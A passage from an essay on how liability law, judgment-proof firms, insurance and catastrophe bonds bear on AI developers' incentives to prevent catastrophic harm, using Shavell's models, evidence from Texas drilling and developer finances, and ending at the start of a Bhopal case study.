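The company is at least in a better position to find out, and strict liability gives it a reason to try. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its model carries a 0.1% risk of the $10 trillion catastrophe and a 90% chance that the risk is only 0.001%. The average risk is 0.0109%, just above the level at which the precaution is worth buying, so the company buys it and expects to gain about $45 million. If it could learn which risk its model carried, it would buy the precaution only if the risk were 0.1%, and its expected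 gain would rise to $450 million. It should be willing to pay up to $405 million for research that told it which. These figures assume that the company could pay $10 trillion in damages, which no company can.

Negligence gives companies a weaker reason to investigate. Weil notes that reasonable care generally means well-established safety practices, so a company that follows them gains little from discovering a danger those practices don't address. It may even prefer not to look, as it might under the Illinois bill's recklessness standard.

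Having the company estimate the probability also gives the task to the party with the most to gain from a low number. Posner made the same complaint about Brookhaven, where the physicists who reviewed the collider's safety wanted the experiments to go ahead. Kapusta defends them by arguing that physicists enjoy proving each other wrong. Managers may also misjudge rare disasters for reasons unrelated to self-interest.

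Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, also makes a formal argument for negligence, using a model in which nobody knows the probability of an accident and people dislike that uncertainty. He finds strict liability better when harms are independent and victims mind uncertainty at least as much as the injurer does. Negligence is better when harms are correlated and victims are numerous, as they would be in a catastrophe, because strict liability would put the whole loss on one company. The argument is about who should bear the risk, since either rule can induce proper care in his model. The model also assumes that beliefs about the risk are correct on average, which is in doubt with AI.

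### Safety frameworks as a standard of care

AI developers have begun to write down what they consider careful conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks that list dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and describe the tests and safeguards for each. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework.

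A plaintiff could use these documents to argue negligence without a figure for P. If the developer listed a danger, it foresaw that danger. A test that most leading developers run is evidence of custom, and a company that skipped it would have to explain why. A company that broke its own rules would probably find that hardest to explain to a jury, although courts generally treat a breach of internal policy as evidence of negligence, not proof.

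The reports that developers publish about particular models could come closer to supplying a probability, but they tend to describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models called that risk very low but not negligible. Risks of 0.001% and 0.1% might both fit that description, but the $500 million precaution is worth buying only at the higher one.

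Since the companies write the frameworks, a court that treated compliance as sufficient would let the defendant set its own standard. Judges can avoid this by following Hand's treatment of custom, which recognizes that a whole industry can be careless. A company that promises more than its rivals also gives plaintiffs more promises to accuse it of breaking, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less. SB 53 limits this incentive by making a framework compulsory and letting the state's attorney general seek penalties from a developer that does not follow its own. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a $500 million precaution. Damages in a negligence suit over the same breach could be far larger, up to the limit of what the company can pay.

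## When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages a court might award. Even a rich company is judgment-proof if it could cause a large enough disaster.

### Shavell's model of the judgment-proof firm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard analysis of how firms behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. As in Shavell's 1980 model, a firm spends x on care and causes harm H with probability p(x), but here its assets y are smaller than H. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral firm minimizes x + p(x)y instead of the social cost x + p(x)H, because y is the most it can lose.

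If the harm H exceeds the firm's assets y, a dollar of care that reduces the firm's expected payment by one dollar reduces expected harm by H/y dollars. With $100 billion of harm and $10 billion of assets, the firm therefore stops spending on care when another dollar would still prevent $10 of expected harm. Shavell's first proposition is that care under strict liability rises with the firm's assets and that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

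Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is considering a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses. Suppose a $5 billion accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and nuclear power would save the utility $1 million a year over coal. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so society is better off with coal. But the utility can lose at most its $100 million, so it expects to pay only $100,000 a year for accidents. It therefore builds the nuclear plant and spends too little on making it safe. Under strict liability, a firm that could pay for the full harm would make both decisions correctly.

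For example, a firm with $10 billion of assets might run a project that could do $100 billion of harm, and a precaution might cut the probability of that harm from 0.1% to 0.05%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $50 million. But under strict liability the firm can pay no more than its $10 billion of assets, so the precaution lowers its expected payment from $10 million to $5 million and is worth only $5 million to the firm.

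Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive to take care. A careless firm still expects to pay $10 million, but a careful one owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Care is therefore worth $10 million to the firm, twice as much as under strict liability. If care costs $8 million, the firm will take it under negligence but not under strict liability. The second half of Shavell's proposition generalizes this result. Negligence produces proper care at a lower level of assets than strict liability does, and that level is below the harm. For the $8 million precaution, the firm needs $8 billion of assets under negligence and $16 billion under strict liability.

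Neither rule gives the firm an incentive close to the $50 million that care is worth to society. If the precaution costs $20 million, this firm skips it under both. Strict liability keeps a small advantage in the decision to run the project, because a careful firm would expect to pay $5 million of the remaining $50 million of expected harm under strict liability and nothing under negligence.

### Whether carelessness caused the disaster

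Negligence has its advantage only if a careless firm pays for every disaster that follows. Under legal doctrine, however, the firm pays only for harm that its carelessness caused. Mark Grady in 1983 and Marcel Kahan in 1989 worked out how this requirement affects incentives, and Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014) set out the result in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*. In Kahan's illustration, the owner of a cricket ground should build a 10-foot fence but builds a 9-foot one. A ball that crosses at 12 feet would have cleared the taller fence too, so the owner pays only for balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet.

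In the $100 billion example, half the disasters that strike a careless firm would also have struck a careful one. If a court could tell which half, a careless firm would have only a 0.05% chance of having to pay, so its expected damages would be $5 million. Taking care would save the firm that $5 million, the same amount as under strict liability.

After a real catastrophe, a court usually could not tell whether the firm's carelessness had caused the harm. Plaintiffs normally have to show that it more likely than not did, and this test can remove the firm's incentive to take care. If a precaution would have halved the risk, there is only an even chance that it would have prevented the harm that occurred. A court that applied the test literally would award nothing, so the firm would gain nothing by taking the precaution, whatever its assets. Stremitzer and Tabbach doubt that courts apply the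 test so literally. They cite American decisions, mostly about medical malpractice, in which proof that the defendant had raised the risk was enough to send the case to a jury.

They recommend proportional liability instead. Under this rule a careless firm pays after every accident, but only the harm multiplied by the probability that its carelessness was the cause. In the example that is $50 billion, half the harm. The firm has only $10 billion, so it loses everything in each disaster, and care is again worth $10 million to it. The table shows what the precaution is worth under each rule to this firm and to a firm that could pay in full.

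| Rule | Firm with $10 billion | Firm with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $50 million |
| Negligence, careless firm pays for every disaster | $10 million | $100 million |
| Negligence, careless firm pays only for disasters it caused | $5 million | $50 million |
| Negligence, carelessness must be more likely than not the cause | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence, proportional liability | $10 million | $50 million |

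Proportional liability also works better when courts demand too much precaution. Suppose the precaution costs $8 million, and a court misled by hindsight also expects a second measure that costs $5 million and does almost nothing. If a firm found careless pays for every disaster, the firm with $10 billion can spend $13 million to satisfy the court or do nothing and expect to lose $10 million, so it does nothing. Under proportional liability, it can buy the useful precaution and skip the useless one. It will then owe almost nothing, because skipping the useless measure almost never causes a disaster. The rule that imposes less liability therefore produces more care, but it requires the court to estimate the probability of disaster with and without each precaution.

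### Precautions that shrink the harm

The precautions discussed so far make a disaster less likely. Others, such as emergency shutdown systems and evacuation plans, limit the damage once something has gone wrong. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that a firm's inability to pay weakens its incentive to take this second kind of precaution much more. If even the smaller disaster would bankrupt the firm, reducing the damage saves it nothing, so under strict liability it spends nothing on doing so.

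Suppose a $5 million shutdown system would reduce the harm an accident causes from $100 billion to $8 billion, while the probability of an accident stays at 0.1%. The system would reduce society's expected loss by $92 million. It would reduce the expected loss of the firm with $10 billion by only $2 million, because the firm would lose $8 billion in an accident instead of $10 billion. The firm would therefore not buy the system, even though it could pay for the smaller disaster in full. It would need assets of more than $13 billion for the system to be worth buying.

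A negligence rule helps here even with a strict causation requirement. Without the shutdown system, the firm would owe the extra $92 billion, which exceeds its assets, so its expected loss would be $10 million. It therefore buys the system for $5 million, since it would then owe nothing. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan leave open whether courts would divide the harm this way.

A firm that might escape suit has different incentives from one that can't pay for all the harm it causes. If the firm could pay $100 billion, but victims would trace the harm to it only one time in ten, it would undervalue every precaution by a factor of ten. The shutdown system would be worth $9.2 million to it, and it would buy one. Economists had treated the two problems as almost interchangeable, and they are equivalent in the simplest model, where care affects only the probability of harm. A statutory cap on damages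 works like a shortage of assets because it removes the firm's reason to prevent harm beyond the cap, even if the firm could afford to pay more.

Shavell's model treats care as effort, such as staying alert, that doesn't reduce the firm's assets. In 1990 Randolph Beard pointed out that safety equipment costs money that victims could otherwise have collected. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) explains that each dollar the firm spends on care saves it a dollar of damages if there is an accident, so the dollar's expected cost to the firm is only 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability of an accident. If that probability is 30%, a dollar of care costs the firm 70 cents. As a result, some firms will buy too much care rather than too little.

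This matters much less for rare disasters. In the $100 billion example, spending $8 million on care saves the firm about $4,000 in expected damages. In 2002 work on the same problem, Richard MacMinn adds that a risk-averse firm may take more care under strict liability than under negligence with a causation requirement, because it is more likely to have to pay under strict liability.

### Making the firm smaller on purpose

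Limited liability lets a company choose how much it has to lose. The firm with $10 billion could put its dangerous project in a subsidiary with $1 billion of assets. If victims can collect only from the subsidiary, strict liability makes the precaution worth $500,000 to the company instead of $5 million.

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) describes how owners of large New York taxi fleets shielded their assets from accident victims in the 1990s. A taxi's most valuable asset was its medallion, the city permit to operate it, worth about $275,000. Owners split their fleets among many small companies with two or three medallions each, then borrowed against the medallions so that lenders would be paid before accident victims. One victim, left permanently disabled, won a $3.2 million jury award but settled for $132,000.

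Che and Spier use a simple example of a taxi business to show that debt can either help or hurt. An owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion that keeps its value, and the business earns $200. There is a 20% chance of doing $1,000 of harm, which the owner can reduce to 10% with effort that costs $18. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe and carries no interest. The owner then has $200 to lose in an accident, so the effort is worth $20 and the owner makes it. If victims are paid before the lender, the lender charges 11% interest to cover its risk. The owner then has only $167 to lose, so the effort is worth $16.70, which is less than it costs, and the owner doesn't make it.

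But an owner who can also choose how much to borrow will borrow against the $200 of earnings as well, take the cash out of the business and have nothing left to lose. Paying victims before lenders prevents this but brings back the high interest rate. Making the lender pay whatever the owner cannot is worse still, because the lender would charge 33% and leave the owner with $100 at stake. Che and Spier therefore propose paying lenders first only up to the amount the business needs, and paying any further debt after the victims.

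How often companies do this on a large scale is less clear. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 1996 that secured debt and the sale of future income to separate companies were eliminating liability. Steven Schwarcz replied that such a sale only swaps one asset for another, so victims can still collect the cash the company received. That is right as long as the company keeps the cash, but it can instead pay the cash out to shareholders through dividends or share buybacks.

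The evidence on whether liability leads companies to split up is mixed too. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that the number of small corporations grew by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, which they attributed to large companies moving risky work out to small ones. But Richard Brooks found in 2002 that oil companies brought more of their shipping in house after liability for spills increased, perhaps because they wanted closer control over safety.

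### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A legislature could refuse to let a firm run a dangerous project unless it has enough money or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models a minimum-asset rule, which keeps out the firms that would take the least care but also some that should go ahead. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm but have an expected harm of only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an owner who could easily afford the $100,000. For this reason, the best requirement in Shavell's model is always lower than the harm.

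The asset requirement can be much lower than the harm if the aim is only to make firms take care. Stremitzer and Tabbach give a formula for the smallest assets that lead a firm to take proper care under negligence, where careless firms pay either in full or in proportion. For a single precaution whose cost does not reduce the firm's assets, the firm needs assets equal to the cost of the precaution divided by the probability of disaster without it. The firm with $10 billion that skipped the $20 million precaution would have needed $20 billion, a fifth of the harm. If the probability were 0.05% rather than 0.1%, the precaution would still be worth buying, but the firm would need $40 billion. So a regulator could not set the requirement without estimating the probability.

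Insurance can compensate victims without excluding firms that lack the money to do so, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If the firm in the example takes no care, a fair premium for full cover is $100 million, but the firm expects to lose only $10 million without insurance. The other $90 million would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's 1986 model, when a firm's assets are less than the harm, it never buys cover if it is risk-neutral, and buys it if risk-averse only when its assets are large enough.

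Suppose the law requires the firm's assets and insurance to add up to $100 billion, so the firm needs about $90 billion of cover. If the insurer can see whether the firm is careful, it charges about $45 million for a careful firm and $90 million for a careless one. Care then saves the firm $45 million in premiums and $5 million in its own expected loss. The total of $50 million is exactly what care is worth to society. The firm also runs the project only if the project is worth its full cost.

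If the insurer cannot see the firm's precautions, it charges the same premium whatever the firm does. Care is then worth slightly less than $5 million to the firm, because paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. The firm stays careless, but it now pays $90 million to run the project, so it will drop the project if the project is worth less than the harm it risks. A law that made the firm insure the whole $100 billion would be worse for care, because the firm would lose nothing in a disaster and have no reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance therefore reliably improves the decision to go ahead, but improves care only as far as insurers can monitor it.

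Shavell also considers banning liability insurance, as the Soviet Union did. A ban can make risk-averse firms take more care or stay out of the activity, but it does not raise the amount victims can collect. His models also assume that insurers charge a fair price and can always pay. An insurer that could not pay $90 billion would have the same problem as the firm.

### What happened when Texas made drillers insure

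The best direct test of the theory comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. The state had thousands of small drilling companies, and a company that went bankrupt could leave the state to deal with its wells, which can contaminate groundwater if they aren't plugged. A 2001 law required every operator to put up a bond. For most small firms, this meant paying an insurer to promise to cover clean-up costs if the firm failed. Insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

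Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared otherwise similar firms that came under the rule at different times. Each firm had to comply when its annual license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the renewal month depended only on when the firm had first applied. According to an earlier version, Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, about 6% of producers left the industry immediately, almost 70% more than usual.

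Small firms accounted for most of the change. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* reports in its online appendix that the exit rate among the smallest fifth of firms rose from 16.5% in the year before the rule to 28.3% in the year it took effect. Among the largest fifth, it went from 7.0% to 7.1%. The smaller firms that stayed cut their output by about 5%, and the same test on neighboring years found no clear change. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

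After the rule, the number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three, and rule violations fell by about 23%. These results depend more on comparing the periods before and after the rule than the result for exits does, so some other change in the industry could account for part of the improvement. But the number of wells abandoned per lease fell by about two-thirds among smaller firms and much less, in absolute terms, among the largest, as the theory predicts if the large firms could already pay.

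Boomhower studied very small businesses, four-fifths of which had annual revenue below about $1.05 million. The bond paid the state for clean-up, not neighbors who sued, so the study is better evidence about the effect of having to pay than about tort law. The effect of a bond requirement also depends on the size of the bond. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen on large oil and gas bankruptcies between 2018 and 2020, found that the drillers it examined had bought $281 million of bonds against environmental liabilities they themselves estimated at $1.6 billion.

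### Parent companies and bankruptcy

Two court rulings allowed researchers to study larger companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited when a parent company must pay to clean up pollution from a subsidiary's plant. The parent is liable only if it ran the plant's operations itself or if the plaintiff meets the ordinary test for piercing the corporate veil. Some federal appeals courts had previously held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave parents in those regions more protection and changed little elsewhere.

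Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared the two groups in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) and found that toxic emissions from the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The plants were investing less in equipment that reduces pollution and did not seem to be producing more. The study therefore finds an effect on care among established industrial companies, whereas the evidence from Texas mainly shows that the weakest firms left.

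The other ruling, *United States v. Apex Oil* (2009), went against companies. The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin held that a company could not use bankruptcy to escape certain orders to clean up pollution. Michael Ohlrogge used the decision as a natural experiment and found that companies subject to it reduced their toxic releases. Companies thus polluted more when they were protected from liability and less when they were exposed to it, as Shavell's model predicts.

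Bankruptcy is common in some dangerous industries. Nearly 200 North American oil and gas producers filed for it between 2015 and September 2019, according to the energy research group IEEFA. A more recent finance paper, *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, finds that projects pollute more when their owners are more likely to default, and that the link is stronger in places with a high risk of environmental liability. This finding fits the idea that failing firms pass clean-up costs to others, but it is weaker evidence than the studies of court rulings because failing firms differ from healthy ones in many ways. Comparisons between states have the same weakness. In one by Anna Alberini and David Austin, toxic releases were less common in states with strict liability, except among the smallest firms.

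### From leaking wells to catastrophes

All of these studies measure harms that happen often enough to count, and the same test would not work for catastrophes. Suppose 100 firms each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing one, and a new liability rule halves that risk. Over 40 years, a researcher would expect two disasters instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evidence about rare disasters therefore has to come from the precautions firms take or from inference based on smaller harms.

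The inference is reasonable about the direction of the effect, since firms responded when their exposure changed and the smallest firms responded most. It is less secure about the effect's size. The Texas rule made tiny firms answerable for a familiar, predictable cost, and regulators could check whether a well had been plugged. In the $100 billion example, the firm's assets would cover only a tenth of the harm, which suggests a larger effect than the 5% to 9% that followed *Bestfoods*. But managers who pay little attention to remote risks might not respond much even to full liability.

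The studies also compare poor firms with rich ones, but a single large company can be able to pay for some harms and not others. A leading AI developer could pay for most ordinary accidents, as the large Texas drillers could, but might be as unable to pay for a catastrophe as the smallest driller was to plug its wells. A good record on ordinary accidents would then be weak evidence of how well the developer guards against catastrophe.

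Liability for ordinary accidents can still lead a firm to guard against a catastrophe when the same precaution reduces both risks. Suppose a precaution that halves the 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster also halves a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident, which the firm could pay for. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the firm an expected $5 million on the disaster and $10 million on the accident. If it costs $12 million, the firm takes it, although neither risk alone would justify the expense. Liability for ordinary accidents gives the firm no added reason to buy a safeguard that works only against the disaster.

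## What AI developers could pay and what a catastrophe could cost

The companies that train frontier AI models are among the richest in the world, but only part of their wealth could go to compensating the victims of a disaster.

### What the developers have

Anthropic has published the most recent financial detail because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June.

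The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders planned to sell alongside the company, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the company gets nothing from their sales. Its cash, before subtracting what it has spent since, is therefore between $131 billion and $212 billion.

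Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which makes it look much poorer than it is. The loss includes a $72.4 billion accounting charge for the rising value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The company's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same months. The notes would still matter in a bankruptcy, because a lender who holds them is a creditor and competes with victims for the company's money, while one who has exchanged them for shares is paid only after the victims. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already.

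Other creditors could be a bigger problem for victims. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. If a disaster drove customers away, Anthropic would still be bound by those contracts, and suppliers could claim damages for any it broke. Suppose the company had $200 billion left, victims had claims of $1 trillion, and suppliers had claims of $250 billion that ranked equally. The victims would get $160 billion instead of $200 billion.

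Alphabet and Meta publish annual accounts. OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from its own announcements and the press.

| Developer | Revenue | What it has | Value investors put on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion (2025) | Net assets of about $415 billion, including $127 billion of cash and securities (end of 2025) | Low trillions (mid-2025) |
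| Meta | $201 billion (2025) | Net assets of about $217 billion, including $82 billion of cash and securities (end of 2025) | Somewhat above $1.5 trillion (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | $33.2 billion (first nine months of 2026) | $131 billion of cash, plus its part of the share sale | $1.5 trillion at the offering price (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion (2025) | $122 billion that investors committed in its latest large funding round (March 2026) | $852 billion (March 2026) |

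### Why market value is not money for victims

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of shares. It measures what investors will pay for a claim on future profits, and it belongs to the shareholders, who do not owe the company's debts. No one could therefore seize the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic reported in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

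Anthropic could turn some of its market value into cash by selling new shares. Suppose a court ordered it to pay $500 billion and the disaster had left its business intact. New investors should be willing to pay $500 billion for a third of the company, and existing shareholders would keep two-thirds, worth $1 trillion. So in principle, market value sets an upper limit on what a company could raise.

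The limit would be much lower by the time the company needed the money. A disaster bad enough to produce a $500 billion judgment would frighten customers and probably bring in regulators, and investors would expect more lawsuits. Anthropic's valuation moves a lot even when nothing has gone wrong. In October investors were talking about $2 trillion, and on November 10 the top of its price range implied $1.4 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. On its first day of trading the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a closing price of just over $97, which works out to about $1.75 trillion.

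Market value is more relevant to deterrence than to compensation. Shareholders can lose all of it, including the part that victims could never collect, so a company that acts for its shareholders has more at stake than its cash. But much of that loss would follow a disaster even without a lawsuit. If the disaster itself cut Anthropic's value from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion, liability could add deterrence only by threatening the remaining $300 billion.

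### What insurers would add

Developers already carry liability insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the main kinds: policies for professional errors by technology companies, general liability policies for injury and property damage, and sometimes cyber policies. Few of these policies mention AI, but brokers expect them to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright claims, and courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor.

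More insurers now write AI exclusions into their policies. By November 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, was about to introduce generative AI exclusions for general liability policies.

Insurers had little catastrophe coverage to remove. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might be excluded both as a war-like act and as an infrastructure failure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a company with a $5 million limit leaks the data of 100,000 customers and faces 50 lawsuits from them, the insurer still pays no more than $5 million.

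The largest insurance policies, held by airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several such policies, but Trout estimates that no company can buy more than $20 billion of coverage in total. In 2023, American property and casualty insurers together held about $1.1 trillion more in assets than they expected to owe. Trout roughly estimates that their policies cover a total of $30 trillion to $45 trillion. Insurers can soundly promise more than they hold when losses are mostly unrelated, as with house fires in different towns. This would be much less sound if thousands of insured businesses used the same AI model, because one fault could cause losses at many of them at once.

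Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The company also doubts that insurers have the expertise to cover one, and it lists liability among the consequences of a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

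### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose bypassing insurers and drawing on the capital markets, which hold much more money. Their model is the catastrophe bond, which insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company that holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it.

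They assume investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want that 2% back plus another 8% to 12% for taking on a risk that nobody knows how to model. Each year, the developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made cover compulsory and investors gained confidence.

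Even the higher figure is a quarter of what Trout thinks some companies in other industries can already buy from insurers. The price is a more serious obstacle than the size of the market. At an annual premium of 10% to 14%, $100 billion of cover would cost $10 billion to $14 billion, and Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Shavell's case for compulsory insurance assumed that premiums would equal the expected loss. If they are five to seven times the expected loss, requiring companies to buy a lot of cover would also stop projects that are worth running.

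Reti and Weil care at least as much about prevention as about payment. They propose an independent index that would score each developer's safety practices, with lower fees for safer developers. The reward looks small at the proposed size. On $100 million of cover, paying 10% instead of 14% saves $4 million a year, which would not persuade anyone to buy a $500 million precaution. The audits behind the index might do more good than the fees, because investors, courts and regulators could all use the results. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

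The bond also needs a rule for when it pays out. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources, is quick, but the event is hard to define in advance. Paying when losses across the whole industry pass a threshold avoids disputes over whose model was responsible, but each developer then shares the cost of the others' carelessness. Reti and Weil would probably use a measurable event to put the money in escrow until a court confirms liability.

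### Trout's $20 billion test

Since insurers could cover about $20 billion at most, Trout used company figures from July 2025 to ask which developers could pay that much themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and revenue in the hundreds of billions, so he thought it extremely unlikely that paying $20 billion would bankrupt any of them. He thought start-ups such as Cohere, with revenue of about $100 million a year, and Mistral, with about $30 million, would probably fail. He was unsure about OpenAI, which was valued at $300 billion but losing billions a year. He thought Anthropic, valued at about $60 billion, might survive by raising more money.

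Trout concludes from this that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort the industry more than inability to pay does. He had expected a different answer, since his earlier work treated inability to pay as the main problem. He also works for a company that insures AI risks, which might be expected to emphasize inability to pay, the problem insurance most obviously solves.

The newer numbers strengthen Trout's conclusion at $20 billion. Anthropic could now pay that sum six times over from the cash in its October filing, and OpenAI has raised enough to pay it too. Elon Musk's xAI, which Trout treated as a special case because of its owner's fortune, is now part of SpaceX, which investors valued at $1.77 trillion in June 2026. SpaceX would not necessarily have to pay for its subsidiary, and the same was true of the parent companies after *Bestfoods*. The small start-ups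 are still in the position Trout described.

Trout backs this up by guessing that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He may well be right, but it's not clear that this helps his case. If executives would ignore an extra $80 billion at risk, they may be ignoring what is already at risk, and then liability is a weak deterrent even for companies that can pay in full. His better argument is that the standard model counts only a firm's current assets and leaves out the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy.

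### Where the conclusion changes

Trout chose $20 billion because insurers might cover it, and says it is not an estimate of the harm AI could do. Past disasters give some idea of the scale. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack often called the costliest on record, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. Any of the four developers in the table could probably pay for that. Hurricane Katrina, the costliest storm in American history, did about $200 billion of damage in 2024 dollars, according to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

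COVID-19 cost the United States about 80 times as much, or $16 trillion, according to a 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. Nearly half was lost output, for which courts rarely compensate people who suffered no injury or damage of their own. The rest was early deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health. They assumed 625,000 deaths and valued each at $7 million, but more than a million Americans eventually died.

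Federal agencies now use higher values. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million for each death a safety rule prevents. It comes from what people will give up to avoid small risks. If a million people would each pay $13.70 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, a million deaths cost $13.7 trillion. Court awards are usually lower, so the table also includes the $1 million per death that Weil used in his example.

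| Harm | Size | Share Anthropic could pay from $131 billion | Share Meta could pay from net assets | Share Alphabet could pay from net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Trout test | $20 billion | All | All | All |
| Hurricane Katrina | $200 billion | 66% | All, barely | All |
| One million deaths at $1 million each | $1 trillion | 13% | 22% | 42% |
| One million deaths at the official value | $13.7 trillion | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
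| COVID-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

These shares overstate what the developers could pay from their assets, because net assets include data centers that would sell for less in a hurry. They also leave out money the companies could raise by selling new stock. That money could matter a great deal for a $200 billion catastrophe but probably not for a $13.7 trillion one, which would cost more than the market value of any of the four companies.

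Trout's conclusion therefore holds for losses up to roughly $100 billion and fails at some point between $100 billion and $400 billion, depending on the company. At the official value of a life, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 9,600 deaths and Alphabet's net assets about 30,000. The whole surplus of the American property and casualty industry would cover another 80,000, but using it would leave nothing for anyone else's claims.

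Above that range, the differences between the developers hardly matter. Under strict liability in Shavell's model, a company with $131 billion to lose would stop spending to prevent a million deaths when another dollar would still prevent $105 of harm. For Alphabet, which has more than three times as much to lose, the figure is $33.

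## Five industrial disasters and who paid for them

No court has yet ordered an AI developer to pay damages for a disaster that were large enough to bankrupt it. Companies in older industries have faced claims of that size, and what their victims received depended on much more than the company's wealth.

### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a factory in the Indian city of Bhopal. *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson 2008) reports that at least 2,000 people died immediately and another 200,000 to 300,000 suffered respiratory and other injuries. By October 2022 officials had recorded 5,479 deaths, but survivors' groups put the toll much higher.

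An Indian company owned the factory, and Union Carbide Corporation of New York owned 50.9% of that company's shares. Union Carbide had about $10 billion of assets, but its assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, or roughly $65 million. In 1985 India gave its government the sole right to represent the victims. Lawyers first sued in New York, where Judge John Keenan dismissed the cases in 1986, partly because the witnesses and evidence were in India. Union Carbide had agreed to accept the authority of the Indian courts, so the government sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023).

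After the leak, the Indian courts had adopted a rule of absolute liability for hazardous industries, which is strict liability without the usual defenses. This made the case easier to win but perhaps made a large judgment harder to collect. The New York court had sent the case to India, but the government would have needed an American court to enforce any judgment larger than Union Carbide's Indian assets. Union Carbide could have argued there that the new rule denied it due process.

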